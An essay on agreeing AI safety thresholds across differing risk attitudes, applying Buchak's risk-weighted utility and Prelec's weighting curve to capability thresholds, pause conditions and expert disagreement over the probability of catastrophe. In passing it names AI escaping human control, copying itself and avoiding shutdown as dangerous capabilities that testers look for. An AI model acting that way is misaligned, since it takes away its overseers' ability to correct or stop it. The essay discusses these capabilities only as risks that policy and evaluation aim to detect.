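# Agreeing on AI safety thresholds when attitudes to risk differ

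## What a safety threshold is and what a risk attitude is

A safety threshold in AI policy is a limit that a developer or regulator sets in advance. Once an AI system crosses it, the developer must add safeguards, hold the system back or stop building it. These thresholds mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, which could help a terrorist acquire a biological weapon, help an attacker break into critical infrastructure, or escape human control. In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), under which they must set out the thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Each company decides for itself where that point lies, so thresholds can differ between companies. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international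 governance of frontier AI*, paraphrases the wording as deemed "by it", meaning the company, to be intolerable. At the same summit, 27 governments agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

By the autumn of 2026, some of the leading companies wanted a single threshold too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), and a week later OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* (2026) pointed out that Pachocki did not say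 what the first limit should be. Anyone who agreed to a specific value for that limit would be committing to a view on how much danger is too much, and people can disagree about this even when they agree on the facts and the stakes.

### Same odds, same values, different choices

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives an everyday example in *What we together risk* (2021). He and his friend Alex were about halfway up Sgùrr na Banachdich, a mountain on the Isle of Skye, when mist and heavy rain came in. If they turned back, they would miss the summit but get down unharmed. If they carried on, they might reach the top in sunshine, reach it and see nothing, or get hurt on the way. After two summers of climbing together, they knew that they enjoyed a summit equally and dreaded an injury equally. They also agreed on how likely each outcome was, but Pettigrew wanted to go down and Alex wanted to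 go on.

The probability that someone assigns to an outcome is a belief. The stakes are how good or bad that person takes each outcome to be, which decision theorists write as a number called the outcome's utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Since the climbers had the same beliefs and the same stakes, carrying on had the same expected utility for both of them, and so did turning back. If a rational person must always take the option with the higher expected utility, then at least one of the climbers made a mistake, unless the two options tied.

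Some decision theorists reject that requirement. John Quiggin's rank-dependent theory and Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility both add a third ingredient, a risk attitude, which is how much weight someone gives to bad outcomes beyond their probability and badness. A risk-averse person gives the worst outcomes more weight than expected utility does, and the best outcomes less. A risk-inclined person does the reverse, and a risk-neutral person uses the same weights as expected utility. On these theories, neither climber need have made a mistake. Pettigrew infers only that Alex was less risk-averse than he was. Pettigrew could have been risk-averse and Alex risk-neutral, or Pettigrew risk-neutral and Alex risk-inclined.

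Pettigrew stipulates that he and Alex minded injury equally, so a defender of plain expected utility can't explain the difference between them by saying that Pettigrew minded it more. He extends the stipulation to a community of five million people choosing between coal and nuclear power. They agree on how good or bad each outcome would be, and they might all take the probability of an accident from the same official report. In his example, half a million of them, who are more risk-averse than the rest, still prefer to keep the coal plants.

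Real disputes about AI come with no such stipulations, so it can be hard to tell whether people differ in their risk attitudes, their beliefs or how they weigh the stakes. Nick Reese, a former director of emerging technology policy at the US Department of Homeland Security, remarked in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that "we don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures". That might show a difference in risk attitude towards the two technologies. It might equally show that people think a plane crash is far worse than a misbehaving model, which is a difference in stakes, or that they expect AI failures to stay small, which is a belief. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), thinks that sincere disagreements about AI policy usually come down to how fast people expect progress to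 be and what they expect future systems to do. This is one observer's impression and has not been measured. If he is even roughly right, though, much of what looks like a difference in risk attitude is a difference in belief, which evidence can narrow.

### Risk thresholds, capability thresholds and pause conditions

Engineers and regulators use "risk" to mean the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) follows this usage and leaves benefits out of the definition. Benefits matter later, when someone decides how much risk is worth accepting.

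A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm that an organisation will accept. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. For AI, Koessler and colleagues imagine a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points, but they don't give values for X and Y.

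A developer accepts some level of risk whether or not it writes one down. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a system and, in doing so, may be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor will acquire a biological weapon by following the system's instructions. As of 2024, they could find no company with a clear limit of this sort.

The obstacle is partly that AI risk is hard to measure. AI developers lack the decades of data and the well-understood failure modes that airlines have, so their risk estimates are still unreliable. As a stand-in, most developers use a capability threshold, which is a limit stated as something the system can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. The Forum reported in *Thresholds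 for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capability thresholds were the most common type in safety frameworks, the policies companies publish to set out which risks they track, where their thresholds lie and what they do when a system crosses one.

Setting a capability threshold means accepting some level of risk, even though the threshold can look purely technical. The danger from a given capability also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues describe how a company could account for this. It would first choose a risk threshold, then build a risk model that maps the pathways from the system's abilities to actual harm. It would use the model to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk passes the risk threshold, and set the capability threshold there. A company that sets a capability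 threshold without first choosing a risk threshold doesn't know how much risk it is accepting, and it may accept far more for autonomy than for persuasion.

Both kinds of threshold therefore depend on a choice of an acceptable level of risk. Koessler and colleagues say that whoever makes this choice has to weigh potential harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of safeguards should count, and decide how to handle uncertainty in all of these. A risk attitude influences these decisions but is distinct from the threshold it helps to produce. The field's vocabulary makes the two easy to confuse. Some business standards call a company's risk threshold its "risk appetite", which sounds like an attitude. OpenAI's 2023 framework also used "risk thresholds" for what were really limits on capability.

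A pause condition attaches a consequence to a threshold by specifying what stops training or release and what a developer must show before work resumes. The Seoul signatories accepted a rough version when they promised, in the words of a UK government press release, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. Pachocki's proposal is more explicit about both parts. Developers would stop at a measured limit and go beyond it only after reaching a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

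### A project worth +1, 0 or −99

A small calculation shows how a threshold can come out of stakes and a risk attitude. Suppose that a project is worth +1 if it goes well, 0 if it never happens, and −99 if it ends in catastrophe. The units are arbitrary. What matters is the proportion: the catastrophe is 99 times as bad as the success is good. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe. Then:

Expected utility of the project = (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−99) = 1 − 100*p*

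The project has an expected utility of 1 − 100*p* and not doing it has an expected utility of 0, so the project is better whenever *p* is below 1%. At a 0.5% chance of catastrophe its expected utility is +0.5, and at 2% it is −1. An actor who maximises expected utility therefore accepts the project below 1%, refuses it above 1%, and has no preference at exactly 1%. For a risk-neutral actor, this 1% risk threshold follows from the stakes and doesn't have to be chosen separately.

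Suppose two companies accept all of these values and agree that the chance of catastrophe is 0.5%. The risk-neutral company goes ahead. The risk-averse company gives the catastrophe more than 0.5% weight in its decision, and refuses if that weight exceeds 1%. As in the mountain example, the two can disagree even though neither knows a fact that the other lacks.

The example leaves out two things that matter a great deal for AI. First, refusing is worth 0 only if nobody else carries out the project, so a company that expects a rival to build the same system faces a different comparison. Second, the calculation treats *p* as fixed. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), objects to picturing AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their systems. A pause condition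 relies on something like his view, since it makes little sense to state what must happen before work resumes if nothing done during the pause could lower *p*.

### The sceptical argument

The two companies give a sceptic about common thresholds most of what the case requires. The argument runs as follows:

1. How much risk is acceptable depends on risk attitude. Actors with the same beliefs and the same stakes can still put the threshold in different places.
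2. Risk attitudes are tastes.
3. Reasoning cannot settle a difference in tastes.
4. So rational agreement on a threshold is impossible between actors whose risk attitudes differ.

Anyone who accepts a theory like Quiggin's or Buchak's will find the first premise hard to reject, and it allows a threshold to depend on other things besides risk attitude. The industry comes close to conceding this premise, since the Frontier Model Forum expects setting risk thresholds to involve "difficult discussions around normative tradeoffs". The argument depends most on the second premise. Theories on which both climbers were rational give it some support, but a theory can permit a range of attitudes and still leave some of them open to criticism. The third premise is plausible for ordinary tastes, because someone who dislikes coriander has made no error that an argument could expose.

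The conclusion is slippery, because "agreement" can mean having a shared attitude, reaching a shared judgement or accepting a shared rule.

Two companies share an attitude to risk if they both give bad outcomes the same extra weight, or if neither gives them any. If the premises are true, reasoning cannot lead companies with different attitudes to share one, though experience or a change of leadership might.

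A shared judgement is the same verdict on a particular case, and companies can reach one without sharing an attitude to risk. If the chance of catastrophe in the example is 5%, the expected utility is −4, so the risk-neutral company refuses, and the risk-averse company has even more reason to. If the chance is one in a million, the risk-neutral company accepts, and so does the risk-averse company unless it weighs the catastrophe more than ten thousand times as heavily as the probability warrants. The two companies disagree only over some range of probabilities in between. The width of that range depends on how risk-averse the second company is, and whether real AI projects fall inside it depends on beliefs about *p*.

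A shared rule is a limit that several parties accept as binding on all of them. On the mountain, Pettigrew and Alex talked the matter over and turned back together. Pettigrew does not report that Alex became more cautious, and it made no difference to their getting off the mountain. The common limits that Pachocki proposed are also shared rules, since developers would have to stop at the same place whatever they felt about risk.

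If the sceptical argument is sound, it directly rules out only a shared attitude to risk. To rule out a shared verdict or a shared limit, it would need the extra premise that actors must weigh bad outcomes alike before they can reach the same verdict or bind themselves to the same limit. The 5% case and the two climbers both count against that premise. The more cautious party can also keep its caution under a shared rule, because the rule can be a minimum requirement that binds every party and leaves each free to be stricter. With the stakes in the example, both companies could sign a rule against any project with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe. The risk-neutral company would have refused such projects anyway, and the risk-averse company could go on refusing everything above 0.2%.

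## How beliefs, stakes and risk attitudes each set a threshold

The risk-neutral company stops at a 1% chance of catastrophe purely because of the stakes. To see how the limit moves when the stakes change, write the value of the catastrophe as −*k* instead of −99. Since a success is worth +1, *k* is the number of successes that would make up for one catastrophe. The expected utility of the project is then:

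(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−*k*) = 1 − (1 + *k*)*p*

An actor who maximises expected utility therefore goes ahead when *p* is below 1/(1 + *k*).

The risk threshold, 1/(1 + *k*), depends on stakes and risk attitude but not on the actor's own estimate of *p*, which determines only which side of the threshold a project falls on. Beliefs do affect where a capability threshold lies. If two companies both refuse any risk above 1%, but one thinks a certain biological capability brings a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and the other thinks it brings 5%, they will set different capability thresholds.

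### What a risk function does to the threshold

Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, starts by rewriting expected utility. A gamble with two possible outcomes is worth at least the worse of them. Add to that the gain from getting the better one, multiplied by the probability of getting it, and the total is the ordinary expected utility. Her change is to pass that probability through a risk function *r* first. If the worse outcome has utility *u*₁, the better one has utility *u*₂, and the better one has probability *q*:

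Value of the gamble = *u*₁ + *r*(*q*) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁)

The risk function has to give 0 for an impossibility and 1 for a certainty, and it can't fall as the probability rises. In her example, someone who values every dollar equally and has the risk function *r*(*x*) = *x*² can flip a coin for $100 or nothing. The chance of winning is 0.5, which squares to 0.25, so the flip is worth $25 to this person instead of $50.

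In the AI project, the worse outcome is −*k*, the gain from avoiding it is 1 + *k*, and the probability of avoiding it is 1 − *p*. The project is worth −*k* + *r*(1 − *p*)(1 + *k*). This is above 0 when:

1 − *r*(1 − *p*) < 1/(1 + *k*)

The left-hand side, which we call *w*(*p*), is the weight that the catastrophe gets in the decision. For a risk-neutral actor, *r*(*x*) = *x*, so the weight is *p* and the condition reduces to the earlier rule.

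With *k* = 99, an actor with *r*(*x*) = *x*² goes ahead when (1 − *p*)² is above 0.99, which means a *p* below about 0.5%. If *r*(*x*) = √*x*, a risk-inclined attitude, the actor goes ahead when √(1 − *p*) is above 0.99, which means a *p* below about 2%. A company that refuses any risk above 0.2% gives a 0.2% chance five times its proper weight, and *r*(*x*) = *x*⁵ would describe its attitude well.

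### The slope of the risk function near certainty

Avoiding catastrophe is nearly certain in all of these cases, so only the shape of the risk function *r* near 1 affects the threshold. When *p* is small, *w*(*p*) is roughly *p* multiplied by the slope of *r* at 1, and the threshold is roughly 1/(1 + *k*) divided by that slope. The slope is 2 for *x*², which halves the threshold, and ½ for √*x*, which doubles it.

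Attitudes to even odds are therefore a poor guide to attitudes to remote disasters. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports Buchak's suggestion that someone may reasonably care five times as much about the worse half of the possible consequences as about the better half, but not much more. This fixes one point on the curve, *r*(0.5) = 1/6. If the curve is a power of *x*, the threshold with *k* = 99 is about 0.39%. If it consists of two straight lines that meet at that point, the threshold is 0.6%. A curve that passes through the same point but stays low and then rises steeply just before certainty can push the threshold arbitrarily close to zero. In the extreme case, Buchak's "maximinimizer", who considers only the worst possible outcome, refuses the project at any *p* above zero, even if the catastrophe is only slightly worse than doing nothing.

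So calling an actor "moderately cautious" doesn't determine its threshold. If the actor's curve slopes gently at the end, its threshold will be within a factor of two or three of the risk-neutral figure, but if the slope there is very steep, the threshold could be anywhere below that figure.

### A curve that resembles people's actual choices

Squares and square roots are convenient, but do they look anything like how people choose? Economists and psychologists have estimated weighting curves from choices between lotteries, and Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, proposed a formula for them:

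*w*(*p*) = exp(−(−ln *p*)^α), with α between 0 and 1

The closer α is to 1, the closer the weight is to the probability. Prelec wanted to explain a pattern that expected utility cannot. Someone who prefers a sure $100,000 to a coin toss for $300,000 might also prefer a one-in-a-million ticket for $300,000 to a two-in-a-million ticket for $100,000. The second pair divides both probabilities in the first by 500,000, so an expected-utility maximiser who preferred the sure $100,000 would also prefer the $100,000 ticket. But most people see a much bigger difference between certainty and a coin toss than between one and two in a million, which they hardly notice.

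With α at 0.65, Prelec's curve lay "remarkably close" to four curves that earlier researchers had estimated from experiments. He plotted it beside their estimates but did not fit the 0.65 to data himself. Stott (2006), in *Cumulative prospect theory functional menagerie*, later fitted 256 combinations of formulas to experimental choices, and the best combination used one of Prelec's weighting functions.

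On this curve, a 1% chance of catastrophe gets a weight of about 6.7%. The weight drops below 1% only when the chance falls to about 0.003%, or roughly one in 35,000. An actor who weighted catastrophes this way would be more than 300 times as strict as a risk-neutral one with the same stakes.

This figure depends too heavily on modelling choices to give the sceptical argument strong support, though if it held, ordinary human risk attitudes would outweigh the rest of the calculation. Prelec worked within prospect theory, which weights gains and losses separately, so the calculation applies his curve to the probability of the loss. Using the same curve as Buchak's *r*, which applies it to the probability of avoiding the loss, would give a threshold of about 0.08%, nearly thirty times higher. The curve's shape near zero is also partly an assumption. Published estimates agree well that people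 give too much weight to probabilities below around one in three and too little to those above it. But Prelec notes that at very small probabilities, the rival formulas lack the property on which he built his own. Observed choices also don't show that anyone ought to weight risks this way, and it is disputed whether even Buchak's gentler departures from expected utility are rational.

The curve also becomes infinitely steep at both ends, so the rule of dividing by the slope gives no answer. The effects appear when the stakes rise.

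### Raising the stakes

If an actor thinks a catastrophe is 9,999 times as bad as a success is good, the risk-neutral threshold falls from 1% to 0.01%. That is a hundredfold change, whereas swapping a square root for a square changes the threshold about fourfold.

| Risk attitude | Threshold when *k* = 99 | Threshold when *k* = 9,999 |
|---|---|---|
| *r*(*x*) = √*x* | about 2% | about 0.02% |
| *r*(*x*) = *x* (risk-neutral) | 1% | 0.01% |
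| *r*(*x*) = *x*² | about 0.5% | about 0.005% |
| Prelec's curve with α = 0.65, applied to the loss | about 0.003% | about one in 17 trillion |

In the first three rows, changing the stakes has the same effect on the threshold whatever the attitude to risk. In the last row, where steepness is infinite, a hundredfold rise in the stakes lowers the threshold by a factor of several hundred million. No developer could show that a project's risk was below one in 17 trillion. It seems more sensible to read this as a sign that a curve drawn from lottery experiments is unreliable at such odds than as a serious recommendation about AI.

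Two careful people could differ a hundredfold on *k* if one counts only the people alive at the time of a catastrophe and the other counts all the generations who would never be born. Since *k* is a ratio, it also depends on how much benefit people expect from the technology. If success were worth +10 instead of +1 and catastrophe stayed at −99, the risk-neutral threshold would rise to about 9%. A dispute over how many diseases AI will cure is therefore also a dispute over how much risk to accept, even if neither side mentions risk.

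High stakes also raise the certainty needed to dismiss a danger. *Big bang, low bar* criticises the journal *Nature* for an editorial that dismissed the worries of Stuart Russell and other AI researchers as fearmongering. It argues that the bar for taking such a danger seriously should be very low, so dismissing it requires a level of certainty that the editors could not have had. The formula likewise implies that, with *k* = 9,999, being 99.9% sure that a project is safe is not enough for a risk-neutral actor to go ahead.

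### How far apart expert probabilities are

Informed people differ about the probability of an AI catastrophe by as much as anyone is likely to differ about *k*. In the summer of 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and generalist forecasters disagreed widely about major risks to humanity. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up study in April and May 2023 of why people disagree about AI. The researchers recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly. The eleven AI sceptics were nine "superforecasters", who are generalists with good records of prediction, and two specialists. The eleven concerned participants were specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism community.

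The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, online and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not credit the arguments for these limited changes.

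The final medians differ by a factor of more than 160. The organisers had picked people for their disagreement, so this measures the distance between two camps, not the spread among experts in general. But the concerned group is not alone in estimating a high risk. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known computer scientists in the field, has put the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20%. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* cited his estimate during the debate over pacing in September 2026. His lower figure is about 80 times the sceptics' median, though he was describing a shorter period and a somewhat different event.

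None of these numbers is the *p* of a single project, since they cover everything that anyone does with AI over decades. If they were, a risk-neutral actor with *k* = 99 would go ahead at the AI sceptics' number and refuse at the concerned group's. An actor with the same stakes and either *r*(*x*) = *x*² or *r*(*x*) = √*x* would make the same two choices. To refuse at the sceptics' 0.12%, the actor would have to give the catastrophe more than eight times the weight its probability warrants, so risk attitudes as mild as these can't account for a disagreement like this one.

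The disagreement may still be hard to settle. Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the two groups had not simply misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. They asked participants to find "cruxes", meaning questions, usually resolving by 2030, whose answers would move their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The answer was expected to close about 5% of the gap. That figure is small partly because the two sides would already disagree less if one question could be expected to bring them together.

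The groups seem to disagree about something more basic than near-term forecasts. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They also gave similar odds, 30% and 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, including outcomes short of extinction. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median sceptic expected this in 2450, and the median concerned participant in 2045. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and it put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments.

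These are still disagreements about what will happen, so events can provide evidence about who is right, which they can't do for a difference in taste. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their minds, though theory had not. That gives some reason to hope that evidence will reduce the disagreement, but much less reason to hope that debate will.

### Finding out what a dispute is about

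A refusal alone doesn't show which of the three inputs produced it. Buchak illustrates this with two people who both prefer $50 to a coin flip for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but doesn't want to risk ending up with nothing. Alice refuses the coin flip because of the stakes and Bob because of his attitude to risk, but an observer who saw only their choices couldn't tell that their reasons differed.

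Further choices can show whether Bob's caution comes from the declining value of money or from his attitude to risk. If it came from the declining value of money, he would also have to make strange choices about other bets. Buchak cites a result by the economist Matthew Rabin: an expected-utility maximiser who, at every level of wealth, turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all. Hardly anyone would refuse the second bet however large the gain. Buchak has also shown that if someone's preferences are rich enough and obey the axioms of her theory, they determine a single probability function, a single risk function, and utilities that are fixed apart from the choice of scale.

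Nobody is going to put a company's board through hundreds of hypothetical gambles, but three separate questions get most of the way. How likely is catastrophe? How many successes would make up for one? And if the odds were known for certain, what is the highest chance of catastrophe at which the board would still go ahead? The third answer should equal 1/(1 + *k*) if the board is risk-neutral. In this made-up case the first company goes ahead and the second refuses, for one of three reasons:

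| | Its estimate of *p* | Its *k* | Highest known *p* it would accept | What the dispute is about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 0.2% | 99 | 1% | |
| Second company, if it is more pessimistic | 2% | 99 | 1% | belief |
| Second company, if it thinks catastrophe is worse | 0.2% | 999 | 0.1% | stakes |
| Second company, if it is more risk-averse | 0.2% | 99 | 0.1% | risk attitude |

Two companies could refuse the same projects at the same odds for different reasons. A negotiator who asked only for their limits would think the companies were identical, and would then waste much effort trying to talk one of them out of a view it doesn't hold about how bad a catastrophe would be.

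The answers need checking, because people can let caution influence any of them. Someone might report a high probability to be on the safe side. If someone thinks an event is more likely because it would be bad, Buchak calls that pessimism, which is a feature of their beliefs and not a risk attitude. One check is to ask which of two events the person would rather have a prize depend on. Someone with stable beliefs will attach the better prize to the event they think is more likely, whatever the prizes are. This check wouldn't work for the catastrophe itself, but it would work for something measurable, such as whether testers will find that the next model can copy itself.

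Caution about risk can also be mistaken for part of how someone values outcomes, and an example from Buchak separates the two. A woman is offered a swap that gives her $10 more if a coin lands heads and $20 less if it lands tails. She considers the swap exactly fair when she would otherwise get $0 on heads and $170 on tails, $100 on heads and $170 on tails, or $0 on heads and $70 on tails. Heads is the worse outcome for her in all three cases. Her answers show that she values an extra $10 as much on top of $100 as on top of nothing. But she refuses the same swap when she would otherwise get $100 on heads and $70 on tails. How much she values the sums can't explain the refusal, because her earlier answers already fixed that. The swap would now take money from her worse outcome to improve her better one, and refusing it for that reason is a risk attitude.

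### Unknown odds and unequal exposure

The third question stipulates that the odds are known because dislike of unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion, can look like dislike of risk. Suppose that *k* is 99 and that one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% while another puts it at 1.7%. A risk-neutral company that averages the two estimates gets 0.9% and goes ahead. A company that gives the more pessimistic expert twice the weight gets about 1.2% and refuses. If the chance were known to be 0.9%, both companies would go ahead.

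In *Disagreement Aversion*, Bommier, Fabre and colleagues (2022) describe a purer case. A chief executive is considering a project that will return +10, 0 or −10. One expert is sure that it will return 0, and another thinks that +10 and −10 are equally likely. For both, the expected return is 0, the same as for doing nothing, so in many existing models of ambiguity aversion the executive would be indifferent. Bommier and colleagues think that she may reasonably decline, because the first expert could be right that the project cannot make a profit and the second could be right that a loss is a real possibility. Her caution comes from the experts' disagreement about what could happen, so she would not have this reason to decline if they agreed.

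Much of what passes for risk aversion in AI is probably aversion to unknown probabilities. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness. It gives the example of a die that has a star on one face and might have one on three others. One in six is a reasonable answer to how confident anyone should be that a star will come up, but four in six is more useful for judging whether one could. Two regulators with the same evidence might report those two figures and seem to have different beliefs, so it is better to ask for a range as well as a single probability. If a party accepts a known risk of 0.9% but refuses a project with estimates from 0.1% to 1.7%, better measurement could change its decision without changing its attitude to risk or uncertainty.

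Unequal exposure to gains and losses is also easy to mistake for a risk attitude. Suppose a company would collect the whole gain of +1 from the project but counts only a tenth of the −99, because most of the damage would fall on other people. Its threshold is then about 9%. A member of the public who expects a tenth of the gain and counts the whole loss has a threshold of about 0.1%. The company may look reckless and the member of the public timid, but both are risk-neutral and they agree on every fact. Asking each of them what risk they would accept if all the gains and losses were their own removes the effect of unequal exposure. If their answers still differ when the odds are known and they agree on the value of the outcomes, the remaining difference comes from their risk attitudes.

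## Whether risk attitudes are a matter of taste

Suppose the two companies have answered all three questions and now differ only in their attitudes to risk. The sceptic thinks further reasoning can't resolve this difference, because a risk attitude is a taste. Decision theorists disagree about whether it is, and some doubt that a rational agent can have an attitude to risk separate from what it values.

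### Risk aversion as a view about outcomes

The orthodox view, which economists take from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that all rational caution comes from how people value outcomes. On this view, anyone who prefers $50 to a coin flip for $100 or nothing must, like Alice with her bus ticket, have less use for the second $50 than for the first. If two companies seem to differ only in caution, the orthodox theorist will conclude that they disagree about the stakes.

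A simple argument supports this. *Risk*, a chapter of lecture notes on decision theory, proposes that a good decision rule should consider every outcome an act might have and weigh each in proportion to its probability. Someone who gives a 1% chance more than 1% of the weight seems to treat it as more likely than she believes it is.

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that puts this view under pressure. Imagine a draw from a hundred numbered tickets:

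| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Mixed gamble | $0 | $5m | $1m |
| 11% chance of $1m | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| 10% chance of $5m | $0 | $5m | $0 |

Most people prefer the sure million to the mixed gamble, because they don't want to risk ending up with nothing. Most people also prefer the 10% chance of $5 million to the 11% chance of $1 million, because they will probably win nothing either way and the odds are almost the same.

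No set of utilities fits both preferences. Let the utility of $0 be 0. Both options in the choice with the sure million include an 89% chance of $1 million, so we can subtract that from each. Preferring the sure million then requires 0.11 × *u*($1m) to be greater than 0.10 × *u*($5m), but preferring the 10% chance of $5 million requires the reverse.

An orthodox theorist can reply that most people are making a mistake. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book, remarks that the mismatch between theory and practice "may be neither here nor there" when the question is how people should choose. The theorist can also describe the outcomes more fully. When Buchak put Allais's choices to the physicist Sean Carroll on his podcast, he took the mixed gamble, so his answers fit expected utility. But he remarked that it would be difficult to tell his spouse that he had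 turned down a million dollars and won nothing. If that embarrassment is part of the outcome, the $0 in the mixed gamble is worse than the $0 in the other pair, and the popular choices become consistent with expected utility. But if anything about a gamble can go into the description of its outcomes, almost no choices will violate the theory, and the theorist will have little basis for calling anyone's caution a mistake.

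### Buchak's third ingredient

Buchak rejects both replies. In her view, someone can know how much she wants each outcome and how likely each one is, and still have to decide whether to make sure of something fairly good or keep open the chance of something excellent. Two people who want money equally can decide this differently, because they are choosing different strategies for getting it. The risk function represents each person's strategy. Buchak insists that it is neither a belief about how things will go nor a desire for more or less risk.

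Allais's choices are then no longer puzzling. Someone who squares probabilities gives a weight of about 0.020 to the step from a 99% chance to certainty, but only about 0.002 to the step from 10% to 11%. An extra percentage point therefore matters more than nine times as much to her when it makes the prize certain. She will make both popular choices as long as $5 million is worth between about 1.2 and 3 times as much to her as $1 million.

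Buchak thinks people can rationally have different risk functions, just as they can rationally have different desires. She told Carroll that there is "no right and wrong way to set" the risk function. In her view, a romantic who pursues a small chance of something wonderful and a person who wants things to turn out tolerably whatever happens can both be rational.

Medical choices make this plausible. In an example from *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), a patient must either lose two years of life for certain or accept a 10% chance of losing eighteen. The gamble loses 1.8 years on average, so a risk-neutral patient who values every year equally would take it. It would be odd to call a patient irrational for giving up the two years instead. The philosopher Paul Weirich is less permissive than Buchak, since he allows different degrees of risk aversion but rules out risk-seeking.

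"Rationally permitted" is also too weak a standard for the sceptic's purposes, because here it means only "consistent". As Buchak explained to Carroll, decision theorists study consistency. Someone who believes that aliens have invaded her body may be consistent, but the belief is still bad because it doesn't match the evidence. *Risky Business*, a paper on which risk attitudes are permissible, likewise starts from the observation that orthodox theory allows unreasonable beliefs and preferences, since it requires only that they cohere. The paper favours extra constraints on belief. Proving that a risk attitude is consistent therefore doesn't show that it is sensible.

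### What violating the sure-thing principle can cost

The main objection to Buchak's theory is based on the sure-thing principle, under which people should ignore any part of a choice that is the same whichever option they take. In each of Allais's pairs, both options pay the same on tickets 12 to 100. The two pairs are identical on the remaining tickets, so by this principle anyone who takes the safer option in one pair should take it in the other.

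Buchak can answer that the covered column matters because it determines whether ticket 1 would take away a certainty. Someone who cares about a gamble's worst outcome has a reason to consider all of its outcomes together. This is close to a stand-off, since each side starts from what the other denies. Critics have therefore looked for practical disadvantages of this attitude to risk.

Briggs (2020) argues in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* that people who violate the principle can end up with a dominated strategy over a series of choices, meaning that another available strategy would have turned out better whatever happened. Allais's tickets can show how this happens.

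Suppose someone squares probabilities and values $5 million twice as much as $1 million. An organiser draws one of 100 numbered tickets and hides it. If it is one of tickets 12 to 100, she gets $1 million. If it is one of the first eleven, the organiser tells her so and offers her either $1 million or a bet that pays $5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and nothing on ticket 1. Before the draw, she plans to turn down the bet, because that guarantees her $1 million. But once she hears that the ticket is among the first eleven, she prefers the bet, which now gives her a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. If she foresees this, she will pay, say, $1,000 in advance to have the organiser withdraw the bet. She then ends up with $999,000 whatever the ticket, when she could have had $1 million by keeping her $1,000 and turning down the bet. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities avoids the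 problem because she wants the bet both before the draw and after hearing about the ticket.

Pettigrew, the philosopher who turned back on Skye, has also argued that only expected-utility maximisers are rational. In a reply to him and Briggs, Buchak says their arguments fail but accepts that they reveal some drawbacks of her theory. One defence is that the woman in the example could make a plan and stick to it. This may be easier for a company than for a person, since a company can publish its plan and give someone else the power to enforce it.

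Another drawback matters more for AI. Buchak told Carroll that a risk-averse person may sometimes prefer to decide without further information, even when it is free. This happens when the person thinks a plan will probably work and the information might lead them to abandon it. Buchak regards this as an interesting consequence of her theory, while her critics see it as a sign that the theory is wrong.

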